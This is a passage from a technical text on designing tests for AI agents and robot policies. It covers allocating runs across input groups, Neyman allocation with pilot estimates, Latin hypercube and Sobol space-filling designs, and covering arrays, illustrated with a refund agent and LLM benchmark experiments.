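Chen and colleagues show that the same overall bound holds when the tester splits the runs proportionally. It doesn't hold for other splits. If 100 ordinary requests and 100 gift-card refunds all succeed, the bound on refunds is 3%, compared with 26% from ten runs. But the bound on the overall failure rate rises from 1.5% to 2.8%, because ordinary requests, which make up most of real use, got only half the runs.

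Each additional group requires more test runs. To show a failure rate below 3% in each of 20 groups, a tester needs about 100 clean runs per group, or 2,000 in total. Showing that the average failure rate is below 3% takes only about 100 clean random runs. *Partition Testing Does Not Inspire Confidence* (Hamlet and Taylor, 1990) calls this problem "divide and founder". More groups also make it more likely that one of them looks weak by chance.

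### When dividing the inputs helps to find failures

Software engineers argued for decades about whether dividing the inputs, which they call partition testing, is worth the effort. They compare it with random testing, which draws every test from the whole input space. According to Chen and colleagues, the dispute goes back to two books from the late 1970s. One called random testing probably the poorest method, and the other recommended it for a program's final tests.

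Duran and Ntafos (1984), in *An Evaluation of Random Testing*, compared random testing with partition testing by simulation and concluded that random testing may often be more cost-effective. Their simulated programs had 25 or 50 groups of inputs, and partition testing ran one test in each group. Each group had a 2% chance of being one where the program failed on nearly every input. In the other groups, it failed on less than 5% of inputs. Partition testing was only slightly more likely to find a failure, even though these failure rates seem to favour it, since one test in a bad group almost always exposes the fault. In one case, 32 random tests did as well as 25 partition tests, so random testing would be more efficient there if working out the groups took more effort than running seven extra tests.

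Hamlet and Taylor found this hard to believe, so they varied the number of groups, the tests per group, the share of bad groups and how uniformly the bad groups failed. In every variation of the original model, random testing was at least 80% as effective as partition testing.

The formulas show why the difference is often small and when it becomes large. Random testing with n runs finds at least one failure with probability 1 − (1 − θ)^n, where θ is the overall failure rate. Partition testing does so with probability 1 − Π(1 − θ_h)^(n_h), where θ_h is the failure rate in group h, n_h is the number of runs in that group, and Π multiplies over the groups. For example, suppose two agents both fail on 0.95% of all requests, each is tested with 100 runs, and gift-card refunds again make up 5% of traffic.

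| Where the failures are | Random | Proportional (95 and 5 runs) | Equal (50 and 50 runs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of ordinary requests fail, no refunds fail | 61.5% | 61.5% | 39.5% |
| 19% of refunds fail, no ordinary requests fail | 61.5% | 65.1% | over 99.9% |

Equal allocation will almost certainly find a failure if the failures are in the small group. If they are in the large group, it wastes half the runs on refunds and does much worse than random testing. Proportional allocation does little better than random testing if the failures are in the large group, and no worse if they are in the small one.

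Chen and colleagues show that proportional allocation is never worse than random testing at finding at least one failure, wherever the failures are, and that no other allocation has this property for every program. The first claim holds because a weighted geometric mean can't exceed the corresponding arithmetic mean. With n_h = n · W_h, the chance of missing every failure is the product of (1 − θ_h)^(W_h), raised to the power n. That product is at most Σ W_h (1 − θ_h) = 1 − θ, so the chance of a miss is at most (1 − θ)^n, which is the chance under random testing. The table illustrates the second claim. If a group gets less than its share of runs and a policy's few failures all lie in that group, the tests will miss them all more often than random testing would.

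Both the guarantee and the gains are modest. A refined version of proportional sampling divides the input space into as many equal-sized groups as there are tests and runs one test in each. In experiments on published programs with deliberately inserted errors, it improved on random testing by 7.5% on average, with results ranging from no measurable improvement to 27%. When the groups' proportional shares of the tests aren't whole numbers, Chen and colleagues recommend starting with one test per group, then giving each further test to the group that has had the fewest relative to its size.

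Larger gains require some knowledge of where failures are likely. Weyuker and Jeng's 1991 analysis, which Chen and colleagues review, attributed the strength of partition testing to grouping inputs so that failures make up a large share of one group. If failures are spread thinly across groups, and the tester samples those groups too rarely, partition testing can be many times less effective than random testing.

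Hamlet and Taylor's simulations support this. When they made groups with high failure rates less likely to occur in random tests, the relative effectiveness of random testing fell from 90% to as low as 77%. Making the groups more uniform mattered less than they expected. They concluded that partition testing gains its advantage only by sampling more heavily where failures can occur, and that a few groups with failure rates far above the average help more than many uniform ones. This supports building groups from hazard analyses and past failures, which is how the gift-card group was built.

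*A Statistical Assessment of Some Software Testing Strategies* argues that some of the earlier conclusions about the inefficiency of partition testing were wrong. Ntafos (2001) also notes, in *On comparisons of random, partition, and proportional partition testing*, that the early studies counted a method as successful if it found at least one failure. That is a sensible goal for a program that should have no faults, but it matters less for learned policies. The support agent's developers already know that the agent sometimes fails, and they need enough runs in each group to see where.

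### Experiments with language models

Choi and colleagues tested the allocation rules on GPT-5.5's answers to 8,000 multiple-choice questions from the benchmark MMLU-Pro. They grouped the answers by the confidence the model had stated in each one. Because they knew every correct answer, they could simulate 5,000 audits in which a person checks only some of the model's answers. With 200 checks, the typical error in the estimated accuracy was 4.56 percentage points under equal allocation, 2.46 under proportional allocation and 2.41 under Neyman allocation with the true variances.

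By the formula above, random sampling without groups would have given an error of about 2.8 points, so equal allocation was considerably worse than not grouping. Most answers fell into one or two confidence groups, and equal allocation put most of the checks in the other groups. The model was often overconfident, but this didn't bias the results, because the estimate uses confidence only to form groups.

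Liu and colleagues also sorted questions by expected difficulty, but they used a smaller model to judge it. They had this model answer each question ten times, then divided the questions into five groups by how much its answers varied. In their main comparison of allocation rules, they used 3,000 questions from MMLU-Redux, with Qwen-3.5 2B as the smaller model and Qwen-3.5 9B as the model under test. They simulated 3,000 tests for each budget and averaged the results over budgets of 50 to 800 questions.

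| Allocation | Mean squared error, relative to random sampling |
|---|---|
| Proportional | 91.4% |
| Equal | 90.9% |
| Guided by the smaller model's disagreement | 83.7% |
| Neyman, with the true variances | 82.8% |

These are squared errors, so the improvement in ordinary units is smaller. A squared error 83.7% as large as random sampling's means a typical error about 8.5% smaller. Some of the small differences are noise. With 100 questions, the guided rule scored 80.7% and the true Neyman rule 85.7%, but no rule should beat the true one by that much.

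The number of groups also mattered. Two groups gave 88.5% and eight gave 85.5%, both worse than five. Too few groups leave easy and hard questions mixed together, and too many leave each group with too few runs.

Across four benchmarks, the guided rule needed 15% to 28% fewer checked answers than random sampling for the same precision. These figures don't count the work of running the smaller model. On MMLU-Redux, with a different smaller model, the number of checked answers fell from 200 to 144, but choosing them took 30,000 answers from the smaller model. This may be worthwhile if experts have to grade each checked answer and the smaller model needs little compute to answer, but rarely if each of the 30,000 answers is a long agent run.

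### Why small pilots mislead

Neyman allocation requires the groups' variances, which the tester doesn't know in advance. The tester can run a small pilot in each group, estimate σ_h from the results, and allocate the remaining runs accordingly, but that allocation can be badly wrong.

Suppose the tester starts with ten runs in each of the support agent's two groups. The agent succeeds on 98% of ordinary requests, so there is an 82% chance that all ten of those runs succeed. If they do, the estimated variance for ordinary requests is zero, and the formula assigns all 180 remaining runs to gift-card refunds. The tester then estimates a 100% success rate on ordinary requests from only ten runs. The estimated overall average comes out near 97% instead of the true 95.1%, and the formula for its standard error leaves out the uncertainty about ordinary requests.

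Morikawa and colleagues measured how much this increases the error in a simulation with five groups. The largest group had half of the inputs and a 2% error rate, and the smallest had 1% of the inputs and a 35% error rate. Across budgets of 100 to 2,000 runs, a pilot followed by a single Neyman split gave 3.8 to 38 times the squared error of the true Neyman rule. Updating the estimates after every run was worse, at 4.7 to 79 times, because a group with an estimated variance of zero never got another run to correct the estimate. Equal allocation gave at most 1.5 times the squared error of the true rule.

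The same thing happened with real data, a classifier's errors on online comments. The rule that updated after every run had a squared error 1.8 times that of the true Neyman rule at 100 labels and 34 times at 2,000. The ratio grew because the rule kept assigning additional labels to the wrong groups.

The researchers' remedy, TS-Neyman, accounts for the uncertainty of each variance estimate. Before each run, it randomly draws a plausible variance for every group, from a wide range if the group has had few runs and a narrow range if it has had many. The next run goes to the group where it would reduce the total variance most if the drawn values were correct. A group whose pilot runs happened to show too little variance therefore sometimes gets a high draw and another run. TS-Neyman stayed within about 15% of the true rule in the five-group simulation and within about 8% on the comments. It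 needs each result before choosing the next run, which is slow if runs take a long time.

Shen and colleagues studied the case where each benchmark task is its own group and each run is another attempt at the task. They collected 1,024 answers to each of 1,418 problems from six Qwen models, which gave them nearly exact success probabilities for 107 combinations of model and benchmark. They then simulated tests that averaged 8 to 64 runs per task.

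Estimating each task's variance from its own pilot reduced the variance of the average by only 6% to 9% compared with equal repetition, even after the researchers tuned the pilot's length in hindsight. The best pilots used about 55 of the 64 runs budgeted per task, because shorter ones too often gave a variance estimate of zero for tasks whose results do vary. The researchers' own method pools results across tasks. If many tasks in a benchmark sometimes fail, a task with a perfect pilot probably sometimes fails too, so it keeps a positive variance estimate. The method reduced the variance of the average by 13% at 8 runs per task and by 34% at 64. With perfect knowledge of the success probabilities, the reduction would have been about 60%.

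Pooling didn't always help. On one set of mathematics problems, where the model solved most tasks either nearly always or almost never, the variance rose by up to 2.4%. At 8 runs per task, the time lost waiting for the pilot also outweighed the statistical gain.

Choi and colleagues use a simpler correction, which adds half a success and half a failure to each pilot. Ten successes out of ten then count as 10.5 out of 11, and σ_h becomes 0.21 instead of zero. If the support agent also succeeds on four of ten refunds in the pilot, the 180 remaining runs split into about 160 ordinary requests and 20 refunds. Including the pilot, the totals are 170 ordinary requests and 30 refunds, almost exactly the true Neyman split.

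Simply pooling the pilot with the later runs can also bias the estimate. If the policy usually succeeds, the pooled average tends to be too high, because a group with a lucky pilot gets few further runs to correct its score, while a group with an unlucky one gets many. Shen and colleagues avoid this bias by fixing the weights of the pilot and the later runs in advance. Choi and colleagues use the pilot results only for the answers checked in the pilot and estimate the rest of each group from the later sample.

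All these methods are meant to estimate the average more precisely. Morikawa and colleagues warn that the methods can leave small groups with few runs even when those groups matter for safety or fairness, and they recommend a minimum number of runs per group. With only a few groups, such a minimum makes the estimate of the average only slightly less precise. If the tester reserves 50 of the 200 runs for gift-card refunds instead of the 31 that Neyman allocation would give, the standard error of the average rises from 1.11 to 1.14 points, while the standard error for refunds falls from 8.8 to 6.9.

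## Spreading tests evenly over continuous factors

A tester can list kinds of request and give each a share of the runs, but many other input properties are continuous, such as a room's brightness, a table's friction or a document's length. Testing a few fixed levels of each leaves the values between them untested. A space-filling design is a set of test points spread evenly over these continuous factors.

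Lin and Tang (2022), in *Latin Hypercubes and Space-filling Designs*, recommend these designs when little is known in advance about how the inputs affect the result. Engineers developed most of them for slow computer simulations, which usually give the same output for the same input, so the designs never repeat a point. A learned policy can succeed on one run and fail on another with the same input, which weakens some of the designs' guarantees.

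### Why random points cluster and grids waste runs

Suppose a tester varies the brightness of the room over 20 runs of the shirt-folding robot. If the range of brightness is divided into 20 equal intervals, then on average 20 random values leave about seven intervals empty, and the widest untested stretch covers 17% of the range. Evenly spaced values leave gaps of only 5%.

Even spacing works less well with several factors. A grid of five brightness values and four friction values uses all 20 runs but tests only four values of friction. If brightness does not matter, the tester has tried the same four friction values five times each. The repeats help estimate p(x) at those values, but 20 different values would show more about where failures begin.

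*Critical Hyper-Parameters* (2017), which studies how to search for good settings for machine-learning programs, proves this more generally. If only some of d factors matter, the gaps between n grid points along those factors still shrink as n^(−1/d), as if all d mattered. With random points, the rate depends only on the number of factors that matter.

### The Latin hypercube

A Latin hypercube spreads the runs evenly along every factor and combines the factors at random. McKay and colleagues introduced it in 1979. For n runs, the tester follows these steps:

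1. Rescale each factor to run from 0 to 1, and divide it into n equal intervals numbered 0 to n − 1.
2. For each factor separately, shuffle the interval numbers.
3. Give run i the i-th number on each factor's shuffled list.
4. For each run and factor, draw a random number u between 0 and 1 and set the value to (interval number + u)/n.
5. Convert the values back to real units.

If the shuffled list for friction starts with 7 and u is 0.4, the first of 20 runs has a friction of (7 + 0.4)/20 = 0.37 on the rescaled range. Every interval of every factor gets exactly one run, however many factors there are. Mehta and colleagues used this method for the evenly spread tests in AIProbe. In the game Lava, they first drew 100 combinations of grid size and number of lava tiles, then sampled object positions in each.

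The table shows how often 20 runs miss a failing region entirely.

| Where the policy fails | Share of the input space | Random points miss it | A Latin hypercube misses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| One factor in its lowest 5% | 5% | 36% | never |
| Two factors, each in its lowest 20% | 4% | 44% | 38% |
| Three factors, each in its lowest 20% | 0.8% | 85.2% | 84.6% |

The figures for random points are (1 − w)^20, where w is the region's share of the space. In the Latin hypercube with two factors, exactly four runs have low friction, and the design misses the region if none of them is also among the four darkest runs. The chance of a miss is C(16,4)/C(20,4) = 1,820/4,845, or 38%, where C(a,b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. With three factors, the design is barely better than random points.

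With 20 runs, the design always tests the lowest 5% of a single factor's range, because that is exactly one interval. An equally wide failing band in the middle of the range may straddle two intervals, and then the runs can miss it up to 25% of the time. With 40 runs, any band that wide contains a whole interval, so at least one run always lands in it. The test can still miss the failure, because any run in the band may succeed.

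A theorem that Stein proved in 1987, which Lin and Tang review, explains why the advantage fades. Let f(x) be the result at x, and let f_j be the main effect of factor j, meaning how far the average result moves as that factor alone varies. For large n, the variance of the estimated average is roughly

[Var(f) − Σ Var(f_j)] / n.

Random sampling gives an estimate with variance Var(f)/n, and a Latin hypercube removes only the part of that variance that single factors explain. If the policy always fails inside a region like those in the table and always succeeds outside it, single factors explain all of the variation for the first row, a third for the second and a tenth for the third. If p(x) is strictly between 0 and 1, the randomness of each run adds variance that no placement of the points can remove.

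In *LAT*, Roy (2026) measured the same effect on engineering formulas. A Latin hypercube of 1,000 points cut the variance of the average by a factor of 31 for water flow through a borehole, but by a factor of only 1.9 for the reach of a robot arm, which depends on all its inputs jointly.

Testers can extend the guarantee to pairs of factors by building the Latin hypercube from an orthogonal array, a table in which every pair of levels appears equally often. With five levels per factor, 25 runs put exactly one point in each of the 25 squares formed by any two factors. This design always hits the two-factor region, which 25 random points miss 36% of the time. The same guarantee for triples of factors takes at least 125 runs. Covering arrays, the subject of the next section, apply a similar idea to discrete levels.

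### Sobol sequences and maximin designs

A Sobol sequence is a fixed list of points that fills the space more and more finely. The first factor's values come from numbering the points from 0, writing each number in binary, and putting its digits in reverse order after the binary point, which gives 0, 1/2, 1/4, 3/4, 1/8 and so on. The other factors use different rearrangements of the digits, chosen so that the points also fill the space evenly across all factors together.

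Owen (2020), in *On dropping the first Sobol' point*, shows how evenly Sobol' points cover a square whose sides represent two factors. The square can be divided into 16 equal boxes of five possible shapes, including squares, long strips and rectangles in between. Whichever shape is used, every box contains exactly one of the first 16 points. The next 16 points have the same property, so a tester can run 16 tests, add 16 more later and keep the tests evenly spread.

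Many programs skip the first point of the sequence because it lies in a corner, at zero on every factor. Owen shows that this leaves one of the 16 squares empty and puts two points in another. He recommends scrambling the sequence instead, a randomization that moves the first point out of the corner and keeps the balance. The balance also depends on the number of runs, which should be a power of two. On several of Roy's test functions, using 1,000 points instead of 1,024 at least tripled the error of the average. A tester limited to exactly 20 runs may be better off with a Latin hypercube.

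A maximin design makes the smallest distance between any two points as large as possible. It avoids near-duplicates but tends to push points to the edges of the space, and many points can share almost the same value of one factor. A random Latin hypercube spreads each factor's values evenly, but if the shuffled lists for two factors happen to be similar, the points lie near a diagonal and leave the other corners empty. Morris and Mitchell therefore searched among Latin hypercubes for the one with the largest minimum distance. Finding the exact best one is hard for large designs, but standard software finds good approximations in far less time than a robot trial takes.

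### Evenness and the largest gap

Discrepancy measures how evenly a set of points fills the space. Take any box with one corner at zero on every factor, and compare the share of points inside it with the box's volume. The star discrepancy D* is the largest difference over all such boxes. It matters for averages because of the Koksma–Hlawka inequality:

|estimated average − true average| ≤ V(f) · D*,

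where V(f) measures how much the result varies over the space. Owen warns that both quantities are very hard to compute and that the bound can greatly overstate the error.

Dispersion is the distance from the most isolated point in the space to its nearest test:

dispersion = max over x of (distance from x to the nearest test point).

Dispersion matters more for finding failures, because a failing region can lie within the largest gap even if the other points are evenly spread. Dodge, Jamieson and Smith (2017), in *Open Loop Hyperparameter Optimization and Determinantal Point Processes*, make the same argument about searching for a learning program's best settings. Low discrepancy guarantees fairly low dispersion, but the reverse isn't true. If one half of the space has ten times as many points as the other, there may be no large gap anywhere, but the plain average is heavily weighted toward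 the denser half.

Extra runs can also affect the two measures differently. Dodge and colleagues found that a Sobol sequence's largest gap on a single factor is the same size with 42 points as with 61. Minimax designs, which minimize dispersion directly, are so hard to compute that *Design of Experiments for Emulations* (2025) found little work on algorithms for them.

### Distance, dimension and smoothness

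Suppose each factor is rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and the tester wants every possible input to lie within 0.1 of a test. Each test then covers a ball of radius 0.1, and the balls must cover the whole space. The number of tests must therefore be at least the volume of the space divided by the volume of one ball.

| Number of factors | Minimum number of tests |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5 |
| 2 | 32 |
| 3 | 239 |
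| 4 | 2,027 |
| 5 | about 19,000 |
| 6 | about 194,000 |

Real designs need more points than the minimum, because balls that cover a space must overlap. With d factors, halving the distance multiplies the minimum number of points by 2^d. Lin and Tang call covering a high-dimensional space with few points "a very ambitious, if not hopeless, undertaking". In Roy's comparison, the designs still beat random points slightly with 30 factors, but their errors shrank no faster than those of random points as the number of points grew.

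Even a small gap between tests can hide a failing region unless p(x) changes gradually. Suppose p(x) can change by at most 0.2 over a distance of 0.1, and the policy always fails at some point. If every point is within 0.1 of a test, the test nearest the failing point has a success probability of at most 0.2, so a single run there has at least an 80% chance of failing. Dodge and colleagues quote Niederreiter's general theorem that the highest failure probability among the tested points is below the highest anywhere by at most the amount p(x) can change over a distance equal to the dispersion.

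It is hard to know how fast p(x) can change. Liao and colleagues estimated this for their robot with a surrogate model, a statistical model that quickly predicts results on untried inputs. One version assumes that nearby configurations give similar scores and estimates from the results how far "nearby" extends along each factor. That estimate uses only the runs already made, so it would not reflect a narrow failing region between them. A rule can also make p(x) jump, as at the refund agent's $100 limit, where the correct action changes.

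Software testers rely on a similar assumption in adaptive random testing, which draws several random candidates and runs the one farthest from all earlier tests. *A Taxonomic Review of Adaptive Random Testing* (2019) explains that failing inputs often form connected regions, so a test close to one that passed is less likely to reveal anything new. *A Survey on Adaptive Random Testing* (2020) reports mixed results. The method improved on random testing by 1% to 52% in experiments on 12 numerical programs, but on eight other program units the change ranged from a 2% loss to a 9% gain. The method also tends to become less effective as the number of factors grows.

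### Choosing the scale of each factor

Whether test values are evenly spread depends on the scale. Suppose the friction coefficient between a shirt and the table may be anywhere from 0.01 to 1. If twenty test values are spaced evenly over that range, only about two fall below 0.1. On a logarithmic scale, where each step multiplies the friction by the same amount, ten do. The logarithmic scale is better if going from 0.01 to 0.02 is expected to affect the robot about as much as going from 0.5 to 1.

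Testers can also space the test points according to real use, so that each interval contains the same share of actual cases. The plain average of the results then estimates the average success rate in real use, but rare values get few tests.

The range over which a factor is tested affects how important it looks. Liao and colleagues found their policy most sensitive to the object's position, slightly less to the camera viewpoint and least to the table's height. But they moved the object about 6 inches from its training area, the camera about 2.5 feet and the table 1 inch. They point out that a tester who moved the object only slightly could conclude that position doesn't matter.

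Some combinations of values may also be impossible, for example because the arm can't reach them. Discarding those points from a Latin hypercube leaves some intervals empty. It is better to describe the inputs with quantities that make most combinations possible. A study of surgical robots shows how much this choice can matter.

### Similar coverage, different failures

Jiang, Li and colleagues tested the control software of a simulated eye-surgery robot in *Simulation-Based Testing of RCM-Constrained Robotic Software via Task Manifolds* (2026). The robot had to pull a needle out of the eye through a fixed entry port without touching the surrounding tissue. The researchers described the needle's starting position in three ways: by the coordinates of its tip, by two angles and an insertion depth, and by a compressed summary of the motor commands. They searched each of these spaces with random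 points, a regular grid and a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly varies and recombines the inputs that caused failures or came closest to causing them.

To compare coverage, they divided the possible starting positions into 5,075 cells. They also sorted the failures into seven patterns by the needle's path up to the first violation.

| Search | Description of the start | Runs | Cells visited | Failures | Patterns found |
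|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Tip coordinates | 18,412 | 51% | 943 | 1 |
| Random | Angles and depth | 18,412 | 52% | 624 | 6 |
| Random | Motor summary | 18,412 | 50% | 409 | 1 |
| Grid | Tip coordinates | 3,846 | 48% | 384 | 3 |
| Grid | Angles and depth | 5,075 | 100% | 458 | 3 |
| Grid | Motor summary | 30,027 | 56% | 1,000 | 2 |
| Genetic | Tip coordinates | 18,412 | 21% | 12,526 | 2 |
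| Genetic | Angles and depth | 18,412 | 12% | 16,477 | 7 |
| Genetic | Motor summary | 18,412 | 9% | 14,408 | 2 |

For random and genetic search, the coverage figures are averages over four sets of 4,603 runs.

Random search reached about half of the cells with each of the three descriptions, but it found more than one kind of failure only with the angles and depth. The extra kinds made up only 15 of the 624 failures, but if they had been equally common in the other two spaces, 18,412 runs in each would almost certainly have found some. One likely reason for the difference is that all possible needle directions meet at the entry port, so tip positions spread evenly through the eye include very few close to it.

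The cells were defined by the same angles and depths that the grid varied, so the grid was guaranteed to visit every cell. It still missed four of the seven failure patterns, because inputs in the same cell can fail in different ways. The genetic search found all seven in only 12% of the cells. It started from earlier knowledge of where failures were likely, which gave it some advantage in the comparison, and its 89% failure rate doesn't measure how often the controller fails in ordinary operation. The study also tested a conventional controller on a single task, so its numbers don't apply to learned policies. But a learned policy is unlikely to behave more uniformly within a cell, so tests with high coverage would probably miss at least as many of its failure patterns.

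### Text inputs and language-model agents

A tester might try to spread prompts evenly in the same way. Language models can convert a text into an embedding, which is a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. Texts with similar meanings usually have embeddings that are close together, so the tester could choose prompts whose embeddings are far apart.

But the distance between embeddings doesn't always match the difference in difficulty. Requests to refund $99 and $101 are almost the same text, yet the refund agent should carry out one and pass the other to a human. A polite request and an angry one may lie far apart although the agent handles both equally well. The reordered multiple-choice questions described earlier are a real example. Reordering kept every word and the right answer the same, but often changed the old model's choice. Unless p(x) changes gradually, small gaps between tested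 embeddings don't guarantee anything about the inputs that fall in those gaps. With hundreds of dimensions, keeping the gaps small would take too many tests anyway, and most points in the embedding space don't correspond to any sensible text.

Experiments on ordinary programs that read text support the same conclusion. The adaptive random testing survey reports results ranging from a 48% loss in effectiveness on one kind of web identifier to a 462% gain on date formats. Jiang and colleagues also note that geometry can't describe phrasing or the history of an interaction, so tests of robots that follow spoken instructions need other factors as well. Testers can still use embeddings to avoid near-duplicate prompts, but not as evidence that the prompts cover the input space.

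Space-filling designs suit the parts of an agent's situation that are quantities. For the refund agent, these include the length of the policy document, the number of orders on the customer's account and the delay before a tool replies. All three can vary by a factor of a hundred or more, so a logarithmic scale makes sense. If an account can have 1 to 1,000 orders, a value of 0.37 on the rescaled range from 0 to 1 means 1,000^0.37, or about 13 orders. If delays run from 0.1 to 100 seconds, a Latin hypercube with 20 runs always includes one delay above about 71 seconds. An agent that gives up on a tool after a minute would therefore face a delay longer than that at least once, whereas 20 random delays on the same scale would all be shorter than a minute about a fifth of the time.

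The tester should vary the quantity without changing the task. For example, a longer policy document may also contain more exceptions, so a drop in success could come from the length or from the exceptions. The tester can separate the two by lengthening the document with realistic but irrelevant paragraphs.

The tester can also directly set only the starting conditions of a run. Witmeur, Cruz and colleagues (2026), in *A Reinforcement Learning Approach to Space-Filling Input Design for Nonlinear System Identification*, describe the same problem in mechanical systems, whose state depends on the starting point and every input since. They trained a program to choose each input so that the system visited as much of its state space as possible. In a test of an agent, the tester similarly chooses how long the first document is, but how much text the agent has accumulated by its twentieth step depends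 on its searches and the replies it received. The tester can log the amount of accumulated text to see which values the runs reached, and add longer tasks if all the runs stayed short.

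## Testing combinations of factors with covering arrays

Even spacing helps little when a factor has only a few levels, such as the identity evidence that a customer gives the refund agent. The tester then has to choose which combinations of levels to run. A covering array is a table of tests in which every combination of levels of any t factors appears at least once. Testers call t the array's strength, and they call an array of strength 2 pairwise. CA(N; t, k, v) denotes a covering array of strength t with N tests of k factors, each with v levels.

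Four factors in the refund model have three levels each, which makes 81 combinations. The following CA(9; 2, 4, 3) covers all their pairs in nine tests:

| Test | User tone | Identity evidence | Amount | Tool condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | calm | matches | under $100 | working |
| 2 | calm | missing | exactly $100 | all down |
| 3 | calm | another account | over $100 | first reply lost |
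| 4 | impatient | matches | exactly $100 | first reply lost |
| 5 | impatient | missing | over $100 | working |
| 6 | impatient | another account | under $100 | all down |
| 7 | skeptical | matches | over $100 | all down |
| 8 | skeptical | missing | under $100 | first reply lost |
| 9 | skeptical | another account | exactly $100 | working |

Any two columns contain all nine pairs of their levels. Missing identity evidence, for example, appears once with each amount and once with each tool condition. There are six ways to choose two columns, so the array has 54 pairs to cover. Each test contains six pairs, so covering all 54 takes at least nine tests. Nine combinations drawn at random would contain about 35 of the pairs on average.

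The array covers only a third of the triples. There are four ways to choose three columns and 27 combinations of levels for each, which makes 108 triples. Each test covers four, so nine tests cover 36. One missing triple combines a matching identity, an amount under $100 and a lost first reply, which is the most ordinary situation in which the agent could pay twice.

A t-way interaction is a failure that occurs only when t factors are at particular levels at the same time. The table shows how likely nine tests are to include one.

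| Levels the failure needs | Share of the 81 combinations | Nine random tests include it | The array includes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 33% | 97% | always |
| Two | 11% | 65% | always |
| Three | 3.7% | 29% | 33% |
| Four | 1.2% | 10.6% | 11.1% |

The array is therefore clearly better for testing pairs of factors, but barely better for testing larger interactions. Its value depends on how many factors must combine to cause a typical failure.

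### Building an array

Any t factors with v levels each have v^t combinations, and each test covers only one of them. An array of strength t therefore needs at least v^t tests. The nine-test array meets this bound exactly, but larger arrays usually can't.

The in-parameter-order method builds an array one factor at a time. To cover pairs, it starts with every combination of the first two factors, such as the nine combinations of identity and amount. It then adds the third factor as a new column and goes down the rows, giving each row the level that covers the most new pairs. If some pairs are still missing, it adds rows for them and leaves the other entries in those rows open so later steps can use them. It repeats this for each remaining factor. For a higher strength t, it starts with every combination of the first t factors.

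The method chooses well at each step but doesn't look ahead. Adding tool condition creates 18 new pairs to cover, and each of the nine rows can cover at most two of them, so if any row covers fewer, the method needs an extra row. The way it breaks a tie between two levels early in the column can make this unavoidable later, so it may produce ten or eleven tests where nine would be enough.

The number of tests needed grows slowly as factors are added. Serra, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Combinatorial Testing with Constraints*, give the exact rule for pairs of two-level factors: N tests can cover up to C(N − 1, ⌈N/2⌉) factors, where ⌈N/2⌉ is N/2 rounded up. Six tests are enough for 10 factors, ten for 126, and twenty for 92,378. So few tests are enough because each test of k factors covers k(k − 1)/2 pairs.

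Raising the strength requires more tests. Among the rows where one factor has a particular level, the other factors must form an array of strength t − 1. Each of the v levels needs its own set of rows, so the smallest array of strength t has at least v times as many rows as the smallest array of strength t − 1 with one factor fewer. For 18 two-level factors, the smallest arrays have 8 tests for pairs, 18 for triples and 36 for quadruples, compared with 262,144 for all combinations. Hiess and Kampel (2025), in *Determining Covering Array Numbers via Balanced Covering Arrays*, proved the minimums for triples and quadruples with the help of a computation that ran for almost 512 days. Practical tools produce arrays that are only close to the minimum size.

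When factors have different numbers of levels, the lower bound on the number of tests is the product of the t largest level counts. The full refund model has one factor with four levels, four with three and one with two, so covering its pairs takes at least 4 × 3 = 12 tests. The model has 648 possible combinations, and 12 of them are enough to cover all 134 pairs.

But a test can contain a pair without testing how the agent handles it. In one such array of 12 tests, only one test combines a matching identity with a lost first reply, and its amount is over $100. The agent should pass that request to a human, so no test in the array checks what the agent does when the confirmation of a payment is lost. For the 48 combinations where a correct agent risks paying twice, the tester can add a second array of 12 tests that covers every pair of values for request type, tone, amount and language among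 them.

Impossible combinations make arrays harder to build. In the nine-test array, every pair appears only once, so removing one impossible test would lose six pairs. The generator has to avoid such tests from the start. *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing* gives an example with four factors (operating system, browser, network and database), where one rule excludes 2 of the 36 combinations and nine tests still cover every pair. Rules can also imply further rules. For example, if A requires B and B requires C, then A also requires C. Serra and colleagues note that even rules about pairs of two-level factors make finding the smallest array NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every large case quickly. Free tools such as ACTS, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), accept constraints and still find good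 arrays.

### How many factors trigger a software fault

The case for covering arrays rests mainly on studies of ordinary software that counted how many conditions had to hold at once to trigger each known fault. Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004), in *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing*, examined 329 error reports from a NASA system for scientific data and compared them with earlier studies. The earlier results include these:

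| Software | Faults that needed at most two conditions, or that pairwise tests found | Most conditions needed |
|---|---|---|
| Recalled medical devices | 97% of 109 recalls | 4 |
| Mozilla browser and Apache server | over 70% | 6 |
| NASA's planner for the Deep Space 1 spacecraft | over 80% of two kinds of planning flaw, but about half of engine and interface bugs | not studied |

In the software Kuhn and colleagues reviewed, no fault needed more than six conditions to trigger it. NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* calls this pattern the "interaction rule": one or two factors cause most failures, and progressively fewer failures need three or more. If no failure needs more than t factors, then covering every t-way combination is in some sense as good as testing everything. NIST recommends setting t between four and six for strong assurance.

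This guarantee depends on a condition that nobody can check in advance. The data are also incomplete, since only 109 of the 342 recalls in the medical study had reports detailed enough to count the conditions that triggered the fault. Simple faults may be easier to describe, which would make the rule look stronger than it is. Faults that need many rare conditions may also go unnoticed and never enter a database. An older NIST page, *Number of Interactions Involved in Software Failures*, calls the data "certainly not conclusive" and notes that one of its six studies used errors that researchers had inserted deliberately.

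Some later summaries overstate how many faults pairwise arrays find. IEEE's overview *Combinatorial Testing* gives a range of 90% to 97%. The results for medical devices support the upper figure, but those for the browser, the server and the spacecraft planner are below 90%.

Kuhn and colleagues also assumed that variables have a few discrete values and that failures don't depend on complex sequences of events. They warned that the approach may work less well where the order of events matters. A language-model agent often violates both assumptions, because its inputs are free text and a mistake at its twentieth step may depend on the order in which it received earlier replies.

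### Why learned policies may differ

NIST's example of a two-factor fault is a program that fails when the altitude is 0 and the volume is below 2.2. In ordinary software, such a fault usually comes from a piece of code that goes wrong whenever both conditions hold. A learned policy may instead fail because many factors each make success slightly less likely and enough of them occur together.

Suppose an agent succeeds on 98% of easy requests, so its odds of success are 49 to 1. Suppose also that each of six possible difficulties, such as typing errors or a long document, divides those odds by three.

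| Difficulties present | Success probability |
|---|---|
| 0 | 98% |
| 1 | 94% |
| 2 | 84% |
| 3 | 64% |
| 4 | 38% |
| 5 | 17% |
| 6 | 6% |

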